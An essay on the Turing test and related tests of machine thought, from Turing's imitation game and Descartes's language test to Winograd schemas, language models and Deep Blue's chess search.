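# Language as the Test of Thinking in Machines

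## What did Turing ask, and what did he put in its place?

A Turing test judges a machine by whether people can tell its conversation apart from a person's. It is named after Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who in 1936 described the abstract machine that underlies the modern computer, and who broke German naval ciphers during the Second World War. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaced it with a question about a game.

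The test draws on a broader idea, the language test, which holds that open-ended, sensible use of language is good evidence of thought, whether or not the speaker is imitating anybody. In Turing's day the rival test of thought was chess. People who favour the language test tend to regard programs that play chess, or that recognise faces or handwriting, as doing something less than thinking. On their view a chess program only searches, generating possible continuations and comparing their outcomes. A program that recognises faces only finds regularities, fitting a rule to many examples so that the rule gives the right output for similar new cases. Whether this contrast holds up is a more pressing question now that machines can talk.

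Turing dropped the original question because he saw no good way to define its terms. If "machine" and "think" were defined by ordinary usage, he wrote, the answer would have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes the Oxford dictionary of the time, which extended the word "machine" to people who act only from habit or by rule, "without intelligence". A poll in 1950 might well have returned a "no" that reflected this usage and told nobody anything about computers. Later in the paper, Turing calls the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he concedes that he cannot abandon it altogether because people will disagree about whether the substitution is fair.

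### The imitation game

Turing first describes the game with three human players, a man (A), a woman (B) and a questioner of either sex (C). C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C asks them questions, and they type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. At the end, C must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of X's hair, and X is the man, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B tries to help C, and probably does best by telling the truth. She can say that she is the woman, but A can make the same claim.

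Turing then puts a machine in A's place and asks whether the questioner will go wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. This question replaces "Can machines think?", so the round with two human players sets the score the machine has to match. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called that round a red herring. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's papers, replies that it is part of the scoring. This must be right, since Turing's paper gives no other pass mark.

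Turing is inconsistent about who the human opponent is. At first B still seems to be a woman, several pages later B is "a man", and in one passage a second machine takes the part. Gonçalves counts four pairings in all. Some commentators have concluded that the machine has to pass specifically for a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because in 1952 Turing said simply that the machine must pretend to be a man. Nearly everyone now uses "the imitation game" to mean the plain version, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must say which is which.

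The questions may be about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines because it never could write poetry, and a chess position with a mate in one. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After thirty seconds the player answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the mistake there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine with the right program would make arithmetic errors on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The answers are typed, so traits Turing thought irrelevant, such as a machine's looks or a man's being slower than an aeroplane, do not count.

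Turing allows only digital computers to play. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. So the question comes down to whether some program would let a big and fast enough computer play A's part well. The question is about imaginable computers, and the machine then running in Manchester, which could store about 165,000 binary digits, was not a serious candidate.

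### Chess came first

Turing began with chess rather than conversation. In February 1946, in a proposal for an electronic calculator, he asked whether the machine could play chess, and chess remained his usual example for the next three years. In his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", he considered several fields in which a machine might show intelligence. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, as "the most human of these activities", but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and on being able to move about, so he stayed with chess. The report ends with a small experiment in which one person plays chess against two opponents, another person and a "paper machine", meaning a person who works out every move by following written rules with pencil and paper. Turing wrote that the player may find it quite difficult to tell which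 opponent is which, and that he had done something of the kind.

According to Gonçalves, an argument in Manchester led Turing to choose conversation as the test. In October 1949 the university's philosophy department held a seminar on "Mind and Machine", where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi stressed the difference between formal rules and the informal ones that people live by. Polanyi dismissed chess as a test because a machine can play a routine game to the extent that somebody can specify the rules. In a lecture that June, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that speech sets human intelligence apart from that of other animals. Turing read the lecture, probably around Christmas, and marked a passage about Descartes and parrots. A test by conversation met both men's objections, because it relied on language and nobody can easily write down the rules of good conversation.

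This is a plausible reconstruction from seminar minutes, pencil marks and dates. Turing gives a different reason in the paper, which is that question and answer can bring in almost any field of human activity. On that view, chess is one of the things a questioner can bring up, rather than an alternative to conversation.

Turing had not given up on chess as a project. On the last page he asks which intellectual fields machines should tackle first. He says many people favour something very abstract, like chess. Another option is to give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He does not know which is right and thinks people should try both. This advice is about where to start building, and it does not change the test.

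### The forecasts

The 1950 paper contains two forecasts that readers often confuse. The first is about the game. Turing believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could be programmed to play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A questioner who was right 70 per cent of the time would still do noticeably better than a coin toss. The figure is a prediction, not a pass mark. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* rightly insists, one can adjust the length of the session and the success rate, and the test may still be a good one even if Turing was wrong about the year 2000.

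Turing's other forecast was that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In a way this returns to the Gallup poll, because he had refused to settle the question by asking how people use the word "think" and was now predicting how they would come to use it. Gonçalves reads the two forecasts as one, with the percentage as a figurative way of describing the cultural change. That reading seems doubtful, since a program could mislead three questioners in ten while everyone still denied that it thinks.

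Turing was more cautious in a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, which Copeland prints. He described a version of the test with a jury. The jurors, none of them expert about machines, type questions to a hidden respondent that is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. The mathematician Max Newman remarked that this would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years, I should say." This need not conflict with his 1950 forecast, because five minutes with an average questioner is much easier to survive than an examination without limits, and in 1950 he still expected the questioner to be right most of the time.

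### What would passing show?

A sufficient condition for thought guarantees that there is thought, while a necessary condition is one without which there is no thought. Copeland illustrates the difference with breathing in his introduction to Turing's paper. Anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, so spontaneous breathing is sufficient for life, but it is not necessary, because a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

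Several well-known writers, including the philosopher Ned Block and Hodges, have read the test as a definition of thinking, which would make passing it both necessary and sufficient for thinking. Turing's own words are evidence against this reading. He speaks of a "criterion", and when Jefferson asked him on the radio whether he had a mechanical definition, he said he did not want to give one. If he had to, he could say little more than that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

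Turing also makes it fairly plain that a machine could think and still fail the imitation game. He points out that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asks whether a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. That reply makes sense only if failing the game does not show that a machine cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a machine with moral scruples about lying, which would lose as soon as somebody asked it whether it was a machine.

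The remaining claim is that passing the test guarantees thought. Copeland defends it only for the actual world. A lookup-table machine, which converses by looking up a stored reply for each possible conversation so far, could in principle pass the test, but most people would say that it does not think. If "thinks" simply meant "passes the test", the mere possibility of such a machine would refute the definition. Copeland's claim is harder to refute because it covers only machines that somebody could actually build, and the table would be astronomically large.

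James Moor, another philosopher, makes a weaker claim. On his view, as the Encyclopedia reports it, a pass is inductive evidence that a machine thinks, and later findings can outweigh it. If we learned that a human had been operating the machine by remote control, we would withdraw the verdict. This reading probably fits Turing's approach best, since he wrote of average questioners, percentages and juries that judge many times.

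Evidence of thought, in this sense, is a result that is more likely if the machine thinks than if it does not, and the larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a machine one chance in five of being a thinker, which is odds of 1 to 4. The machine then passes a five-minute chat that 80 per cent of thinking machines would pass and 40 per cent of unthinking ones. The result is twice as likely if it thinks, so the odds double to 1 to 2, or one chance in three. Suppose instead that it passes a whole day of questioning by suspicious experts, which half of thinking machines would pass but only 1 per cent of unthinking ones. The odds then rise fiftyfold, to 50 to 4, or about 93 per cent. The harder test gives much stronger evidence of thought even though more thinkers fail it. The Encyclopedia lists the factors that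 matter here as the length of the questioning, the skill of the questioner and of the human opponent, and the number of separate sessions. More sessions rule out luck but not a trick that works every time, so a hundred short chats with trusting people may be weaker evidence than one long session with a skilled questioner.

Readings of the game as a definition, a guarantee or evidence of thinking all treat it as a way of measuring the machine. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, starts instead from the fact that the game scores the questioner's mistakes. In the 1948 report Turing had said that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's reading, thinking is like colour in this respect. Something is red, roughly, if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and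 a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average questioner in an actual game with no subject barred. This explains why the game hides the players and allows deception, which otherwise looks peculiar. People may find a machine intelligent for bad reasons, but Proudfoot answers that the game guards against this because questioners know that one of the players is a machine, they hate to look foolish by taking it for the person, and any habit of seeing minds everywhere helps both players equally. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how real questioners behave.

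Gonçalves doubts that Turing was designing a practical test. He compares the paper with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, in which one varies an imagined case in small steps and watches one's expectations shift, for example by imagining a stone dropped from greater and greater heights until it becomes the moon. Turing similarly swaps the players and enlarges the computer, but doesn't say how many questioners there should be. Gonçalves adds that a valid player must have learnt its skills and cannot have been specially prepared for the game, since in about 1951 Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produced a structure fixed in advance. He concludes that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. Reading the game as a thought experiment does explain why the paper is so casual about procedure, but the texts don't seem to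 support a ban on preparation. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", and in 1952 he was happy to allow the machine "all sorts of tricks", including spelling mistakes.

The machines that now hold fluent conversations are language models. To build one, engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They run an enormous quantity of text through it, in pieces of about a word or less, and have it predict each piece from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct pieces more likely. The trained network can continue almost any text plausibly, and it writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. In further training,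 people write good answers for it to copy or rate its own attempts, programs check its solutions to problems that have a definite answer, and similar adjustments make better answers more likely. Nobody writes down the rules of conversation at any stage. Turing expected something like this of learning machines, whose teacher, he thought, would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

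In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist whose view is close to Proudfoot's, argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. He divides judges into the credulous, who chat and notice nothing wrong, and the incredulous, who probe for what is missing. He finds that the general public has largely accepted the machines and that educated opinion is at the very least divided. Turing's forecast about words was therefore half right, since few people still hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms, but anyone who asserts it can expect disagreement.

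Rapaport has a good case about consequences, because people act on a program's answers according to how the program strikes them, whatever goes on inside it. But he does not leave aside the question of what goes on inside. The essay lists eighteen things that an incredulous judge should look for, from making plans of one's own to caring about truth, and concludes that the models of the time lacked many of them, though he allows that some of the list might already be out of date. Calling a judge credulous implies that the judge can be mistaken, so there must be something for the judge to be mistaken about.

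## Why would conversation show thought?

Good conversation is evidence of thought only if an unthinking machine is unlikely to produce it, so defenders of the language test have to explain why such a machine would fail. René Descartes thought it would not have enough parts to answer everything said to it. Turing thought an examiner would catch it reciting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought nothing could be that good at conversation and bad at most other things, and the computer scientist Hector Levesque thought it would fail to understand what sentences leave unstated. Each explanation has a step that looks weaker now that machines do converse.

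### Descartes's talking machine

Descartes gave the oldest explanation in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagines machines made to look like human beings and offers two "very certain means" of telling that they are not human. The first is language. He grants that a machine might utter words, even words that fit what somebody does to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place or crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he cannot conceive of a machine that arranges words in enough different ways to answer the meaning of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

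*Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* distinguishes a looser and a stricter version of Descartes's language test. The looser version says that machines could never put words together to declare their thoughts to others. It doesn't work as a test, because an examiner would already have to know whether the machine had any thoughts to declare. The stricter version, which Turing's game resembles, requires only that the replies be appropriate, whatever the topic.

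The second means is action. A machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, but it would inevitably fail at others, and the failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. A clock consists only of wheels and springs, yet it measures time more exactly than we can. Some animals also outdo us at particular tasks, but Descartes argues that if this proved they had minds, they would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything. On this view, a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is like the clock, because it excels at one task without understanding.

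The same argument supports both tests. Reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. There are so many possible situations and remarks that it is "morally impossible" (so unlikely that one can ignore it) for a machine to contain enough arrangements. Anything that can handle them all must therefore be using reason.

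Descartes's weak premise is that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. This describes clockwork fairly well, but as Turing stressed, a single digital computer can follow any definite procedure written for it, and a language model uses the same network for every reply. Without that premise, Descartes has no reason to say that a machine could never pass. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, remark that language models appear to do what he called "not conceivable".

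The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two beliefs in Descartes. He believed that no machine could respond appropriately to whatever people said to it, and the Encyclopedia suspects he also believed that only a thinking thing could. The first belief now looks false, but that doesn't settle whether conversation is a good test of thought. One can keep the second belief and conclude that some machines think, or drop it and conclude that answering appropriately doesn't require thought. Descartes is little help in choosing, because his reason for crediting good answers to thought was the first belief, that mere mechanism could not produce them.

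Turing knew of Descartes's language test at least at second hand. In his copy of Jefferson's lecture, he marked a passage, quoted by Gonçalves, that begins with Descartes's point that a parrot repeats only a fragment of what people have taught it and never uses words "to express its own thoughts". Abramson argued in 2011, from archival evidence, that Turing had the test in mind when he wrote his paper. The marking doesn't establish whether he had read the *Discourse* itself, but the parrot also appears in the paper, in a passage about oral examinations.

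### The sonnet and the winter's day

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing answers Jefferson, who had said that he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet out of thoughts and feelings and not by "the chance fall of symbols". Turing replies that, taken to the extreme, this would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". When we doubt whether somebody understands a subject, we examine them aloud. Turing describes an oral examination as the imitation game without the second player, used to discover whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

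He then imagines examining a machine on a sonnet it has written, whose first line is "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. To say this, the machine has to know that the line keeps a metre and notice that "a spring day" is a syllable short. It also has to see that the problem is metre, since "a spring day" would work as a compliment.

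The examiner next suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The machine agrees but objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Its first reason no longer applies, so it has found another. The new reason depends on knowing that the line is meant to flatter and that winter suggests cold and gloom, neither of which the question mentions.

Then the examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the machine of Christmas. "In a way," it says. This answer takes some knowledge of the book, and the hedge is apt because Pickwick is associated with Christmas but doesn't stand for it. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and says Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine replies that it doesn't think the examiner is serious, since by a winter's day one means a typical one and not a special one like Christmas.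 It has recognised that the examiner is teasing and has combined its last two answers into a counterexample, and it can tell what the phrase strictly covers from what people mean by it.

In a cross-examination, each answer depends on the ones before, and the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last reply. Turing thinks this rules out what Jefferson had called an "easy contrivance", such as a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply by a member of the Manchester seminar, objected that if a machine repeated statements such as "I feel toothache", we might suppose there was "a gramophone record inside". That objection applies to repeated statements, but not to answers given under cross-examination. The paper adds that even if a parrot talked and argued like a man, we would be reluctant to credit it with conscious thought, citing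 Locke and Descartes. Descartes is an odd source for this claim, because a parrot that could argue about anything would have passed his language test.

Turing's argument is an appeal to consistency. We accept this kind of evidence from students, so we should accept it from machines. But an oral examination works on students partly because we know how students fake. A student who has crammed has read a few books and runs out of material after two or three unexpected questions. A language model has trained on a large share of everything people have written about sonnets, Dickens and Christmas, almost certainly including Turing's own dialogue. It could answer many more questions before running out of borrowed material, so the same good answers are weaker evidence. An examiner can make up for this by asking things that nobody is likely to have written about. Conversation is a better examination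 than a list of questions because it leaves the examiner free to do this. Whether a big enough store of replies could defeat even that examiner depends on the number of possible conversations.

### The quick-probe assumption

Turing's examiner judges a machine's general understanding from four questions about one line of verse. This relies on what Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?* (first published in 1985), calls the quick-probe assumption. The assumption is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If it is true, the examiner can rely on a conversation without testing the machine's other abilities.

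Dennett explains the idea with a test for great cities. He proposes that a city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The fish dish doesn't make a city great, but a city that has everything on the list will almost certainly have theatres, libraries and good shops too, so the list saves a visitor time. A small town in Montana could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The test would fail there because the town would have bought only what is on the list. It works in ordinary cases because hardly anyone would go to such trouble to pass it.

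So the assumption requires that the tested skill normally comes with the others and that nobody has found an easy way to supply it alone. Dennett thought conversation met the second requirement because it would be so hard to fake. He wrote that people misimagine the test "by orders of magnitude", and he considered it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. That forecast has held up badly, but the assumption is conditional and does not depend on the forecast.

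The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that thinking involves a range of abilities, and playing the imitation game is only one of them. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation is itself a range of abilities. Over repeated sessions, a player needs memory, some arithmetic, the rules of games and a rough grasp of national politics, all of which it can use in other tasks. The Encyclopedia concludes that a machine startlingly good at the game but unable to do well at other tasks is "inconceivable".

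Descartes used much the same word about a machine that converses, so some caution is in order. The reply seems right about tasks that people can set and answer in text. Language models that converse well also translate, write working programs and prove theorems, roughly as the quick-probe assumption predicts. The reply is much less convincing about tasks that need a body. A program can describe how to fold a fitted sheet without being able to fold one. The philosopher Erion reads Descartes's action test as a test of common sense, the ability to do what even the most simple-minded adult can do. He warns that a machine might beat people at limited tasks in specific environments and still be unable to cope with the variety of situations that a person with common sense handles. Descartes expected his two tests to give the same result because he took reason to be a single instrument, and the quick-probe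 assumption relies on the same expectation.

I think the weakest point in Dennett's argument concerns how the machine came to be good at conversation, and reflecting on conversation can't repair it. If we judge a town by whether it has an orchestra, a town that rented one passes along with a town that developed its own. Similarly, what we can learn from a conversation about a machine's other abilities depends on whether its makers aimed only at conversation.

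### What the councilmen feared

Dennett challenged anyone to improve on Turing's test. Levesque tried, starting from a pair of sentences that Terry Winograd, a pioneer of programs that understand English, published in 1972. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated" and keeps the same grammar. Yet English speakers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, usually without noticing that it could refer to either group.

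Readers must be using knowledge from outside the sentence to decide who "they" are. Officials who fear that a march will turn violent have a reason to refuse a permit, whereas the marchers' own fear of violence would rarely give officials one. If the verb is "advocated", the marchers' attitude would explain the refusal, while officials who favoured violence would have no obvious motive to refuse. Readers also draw on what they know about how councils and protesters usually behave. The choice also matters in translation, as Winograd pointed out. In an earlier version the demonstrators were women, so a translator into French would have to write *ils* or *elles* for "they", depending on who was meant.

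In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that answering the challenge's questions requires background knowledge that the words do not express, and that using this knowledge is what we informally call thinking. They saw no other way to explain how people answer correctly.

Levesque and colleagues also wanted to avoid two features of Turing's game, deception and unclear grading. To pass, a machine must invent a false identity when asked how tall it is or to talk about its parents, and they thought a machine should be able to show that it is thinking without pretending to be somebody. They also found that programs in chatbot contests answered with puns, jokes and quotations instead of direct answers, and that two judges could read the same transcript and disagree. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, instead compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball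 hoop, which turns unreliable judgments into indisputable results.

Levesque gave the name "Winograd schema" to a pair of sentences, like Winograd's, that differ by only one or two words. Each sentence mentions two parties and contains a pronoun that could refer to either, and the changed words determine which one it refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big, and the question is what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The organisers pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask the machine which party the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores about 50 per cent, people score close to 100, and a computer can do the marking.

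Pairing the sentences blocks many tricks. A program that always picks the party named last will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it will do no better than chance. The same goes for any clue that does not depend on the changed word. Levesque and colleagues also banned schemas in which that word gives the answer away by itself. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is useless because pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. With these precautions, they thought, access to an enormous amount of English would probably not help much, provided nobody had posted the answers on the web.

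Good Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. In one sentence, Frank felt jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition, so the winner is clearly Bill. But no simple change made Frank the obvious winner, because if Frank was pleased, he might just be glad for Bill. The standard collection had fewer than 300 sentences.

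### How the machines beat it

Programs did badly for several years. At a competition in 2016, six systems, most of which relied on hand-coded knowledge, tried 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 per cent. The organisers awarded no prizes and never held the second round, according to their page for *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In 2018 a system scored 57.1 per cent on the Winograd collection, the first better-than-chance score on that collection, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

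Language models beat the challenge soon afterwards. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates this to 2019, when one team scored 72.5 per cent in May and another scored 90.1 per cent in November. Both teams used models that had first trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, then trained them further on pronoun problems of the same type. Nobody wrote in any facts about trophies or town councils. One simple way to get an answer from such a model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which sentence the model makes more probable.

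Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent. In the 2022 paper, Davis, Morgenstern and their colleagues concede that the critics were right and conclude that success on Winograd schemas is not a proxy for common sense, let alone intelligence.

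Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word association can solve 37 of the 273 sentences usually tested. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is more closely associated with "roof" than with "tree". A program that got all 37 right this way and guessed at the other 236 would score about 155 out of 273, or 57 per cent. Such shortcuts could therefore account for the best score of 2018, but not for the much higher best score of 2019. Elazar and colleagues (2021) blamed lax scoring, subtler clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. Leakage is plausible because the organisers had put the whole collection on the web with its answers.

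The third item on Elazar's list, "leakage", is an odd complaint, however. If it means that a model had seen the test sentences, the score is worthless. But if it means that the model had learned from its reading that large things don't fit in small ones, that is the background knowledge Levesque wanted a program to have. People get much of theirs from reading too. Kocijan and colleagues had a better reason for doubt, because models that could choose the right answer often couldn't give, or even pick out, the right explanation for it.

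In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) gives a reason to doubt the judges as well as the test. He describes an "AI effect", the habit of assuming that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it and then deciding that it never did. Now that machines have learned language from patterns of use, he asks who would have said beforehand that learning and using language takes no intelligence. That is a fair question for Levesque and colleagues, who had called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could settle who feared violence. But changing one's mind about a test after seeing how a machine passed it is not always evasive, and Hofstadter and Hovy had said in advance that a pass would show little.

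The schemas failed as Dennett's city test would, because the list was short and public and people built programs to score well on it. Levesque had given up the examiner's freedom to choose the next question so that the test would have right answers and be easy to mark. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, an early critic, suggested that systems should have to explain their choices, which amounts to bringing back the oral examination. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* points out that free-form explanations are ambiguous and hard to mark. It is therefore difficult to make a test that is both open enough to resist special preparation and tidy enough for a computer to mark.

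### Minds that cannot chat

Some critics object to using conversation as the test, however well examiners run it. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, argued in 1995 that a test of human conversational skill is biased towards humans. The cognitive scientist Robert French had made a more detailed case in 1990. He argued that people who grew up with English tend to agree that "Flugly" would be a good name for a teddy bear and "Flugblogs" a bad name for a breakfast cereal, because of countless associations they have picked up without noticing. A machine without a human upbringing would give itself away on such questions, however well it reasoned. The Encyclopedia's reply is a little shaky on the facts, since one contributor thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a bear, but it sensibly notes that few questioners would think of such questions and that a machine that learns might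 acquire the associations as children do.

Winograd schemas can also depend on cultural knowledge that a thoughtful reader may lack. In one, Bob pays for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must say which of them is "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues admit that this schema might not work so well in a country where college is nearly free.

Gonçalves replies to Hayes and Ford that any bias towards human conversation came from Jefferson and Polanyi, who doubted that machines could think and insisted on language. That may excuse Turing, but the test is still unfair to an animal that can't converse, such as an octopus.

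Turing claimed only that conversing well is sufficient for thinking, so his claim implies nothing about things that can't converse. The Encyclopedia calls the charge of chauvinism against his test "completely beside the point" for this reason, and *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets Turing the same way. Even a person might fail such a test and still be able to think, since the human brain seems to handle language and reasoning in largely separate systems.

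Descartes cannot use this answer. He wanted to show from the uneven performance of animals that they "don't partake of mind at all", so he needed general competence to be a necessary condition of having a mind. Turing did not need that condition, and probability supports his position. If a parrot that could think would still be unable to discuss sonnets, then a parrot's failure to discuss them is equally likely whether or not it thinks, so the failure is not evidence either way.

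## Does playing chess take thought?

A chess program that can't hold a conversation might still think, just as a parrot might. Chess doesn't seem to need language, since some people who lost almost all their language to a stroke can still play. Winning at chess might therefore be evidence of thought that no conversation would reveal, and many early writers of chess programs expected it to be.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first detailed plan for a chess-playing program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He chose the game because its rules and goal are exact, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He also noted that people generally think skilful play takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to "further restrict" what they mean by "thinking". The word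 "further" suggests that he thought they had restricted it before. In a popular article of the same year, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, he called the chess problem unimportant in itself and described jobs such as routing long-distance telephone calls as "semi-rote, semi-thinking".

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a chess program in the 1950s. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual life. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Chessprogramming wiki, *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty.

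### How a program chooses a move

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves, A and B. If it plays A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 pawns to the program. If it plays B, the replies lead to positions worth 2 and 9. The program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it values A at 3 and B at 2, and plays A even though B could lead to the 9. Programmers call this rule minimax, because the program picks the move whose minimum value is largest.

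The program can also skip some of the work. Suppose it examines A first and finds that A guarantees it 3. It then starts on B and comes to the reply worth 2. Since the opponent can play that reply, B can't be worth more than 2. The program will therefore play A whatever the other reply leads to, so it never needs to look at the position worth 9. Several people, including Newell and Simon, independently came up with this shortcut, which is called alpha-beta pruning.

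Shannon estimated that a typical position in a real game offers about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts this to 53,999 without changing its choice.

Few of these lines reach checkmate, so the program also needs a way to score the positions where it stops. Shannon suggested counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with half a point off for each badly placed pawn and a tenth of a point for every legal move available. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. He warned that such scores are meaningless in the middle of an exchange. A program that stops just after it captures a queen, and just before it loses its own, will score itself a queen ahead.

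IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the machine applied this method on an enormous scale. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it had 32 processors and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is roughly the time tournament play allows for a move. Kasparov lost the opening game of their first match in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5.

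Faster search was only part of the difference between the two matches. In IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, Murray Campbell, one of the designers, says the team also "detected more patterns in a chess position" and could put values on them. But people had decided which patterns were worth detecting.

### Flying without flapping

Deep Blue was a clear counterexample to Douglas Hofstadter's prediction, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. He thought programs that strong would have general intelligence, and that if you proposed a game, one of them might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched even in 1979. Hofstadter was in effect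 making Dennett's quick-probe assumption about chess instead of conversation, since he thought nothing could be that good at chess without being good at much else.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind after the first match. In a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He meant that one can play chess without deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings", not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

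This is a sensible way to revise one's view of the evidence. Winning at chess once looked like strong evidence of thought because nobody could see how a machine could win without thinking, and then Deep Blue seemed to show how. A person's win is still good evidence, because people can't examine 36 billion positions and have to win some other way. But the argument assumes that Deep Blue doesn't think, and Simon rejected that assumption in the same newspaper story.

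Simon held that human thought combines a great capacity for recognition with selective search, or knowing where to look. Deep Blue could recognise useless possibilities and discard them, so in his view it did both, though in different proportions from a person. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he said. He admitted that in 1957 he had not expected machines to match people through brute force.

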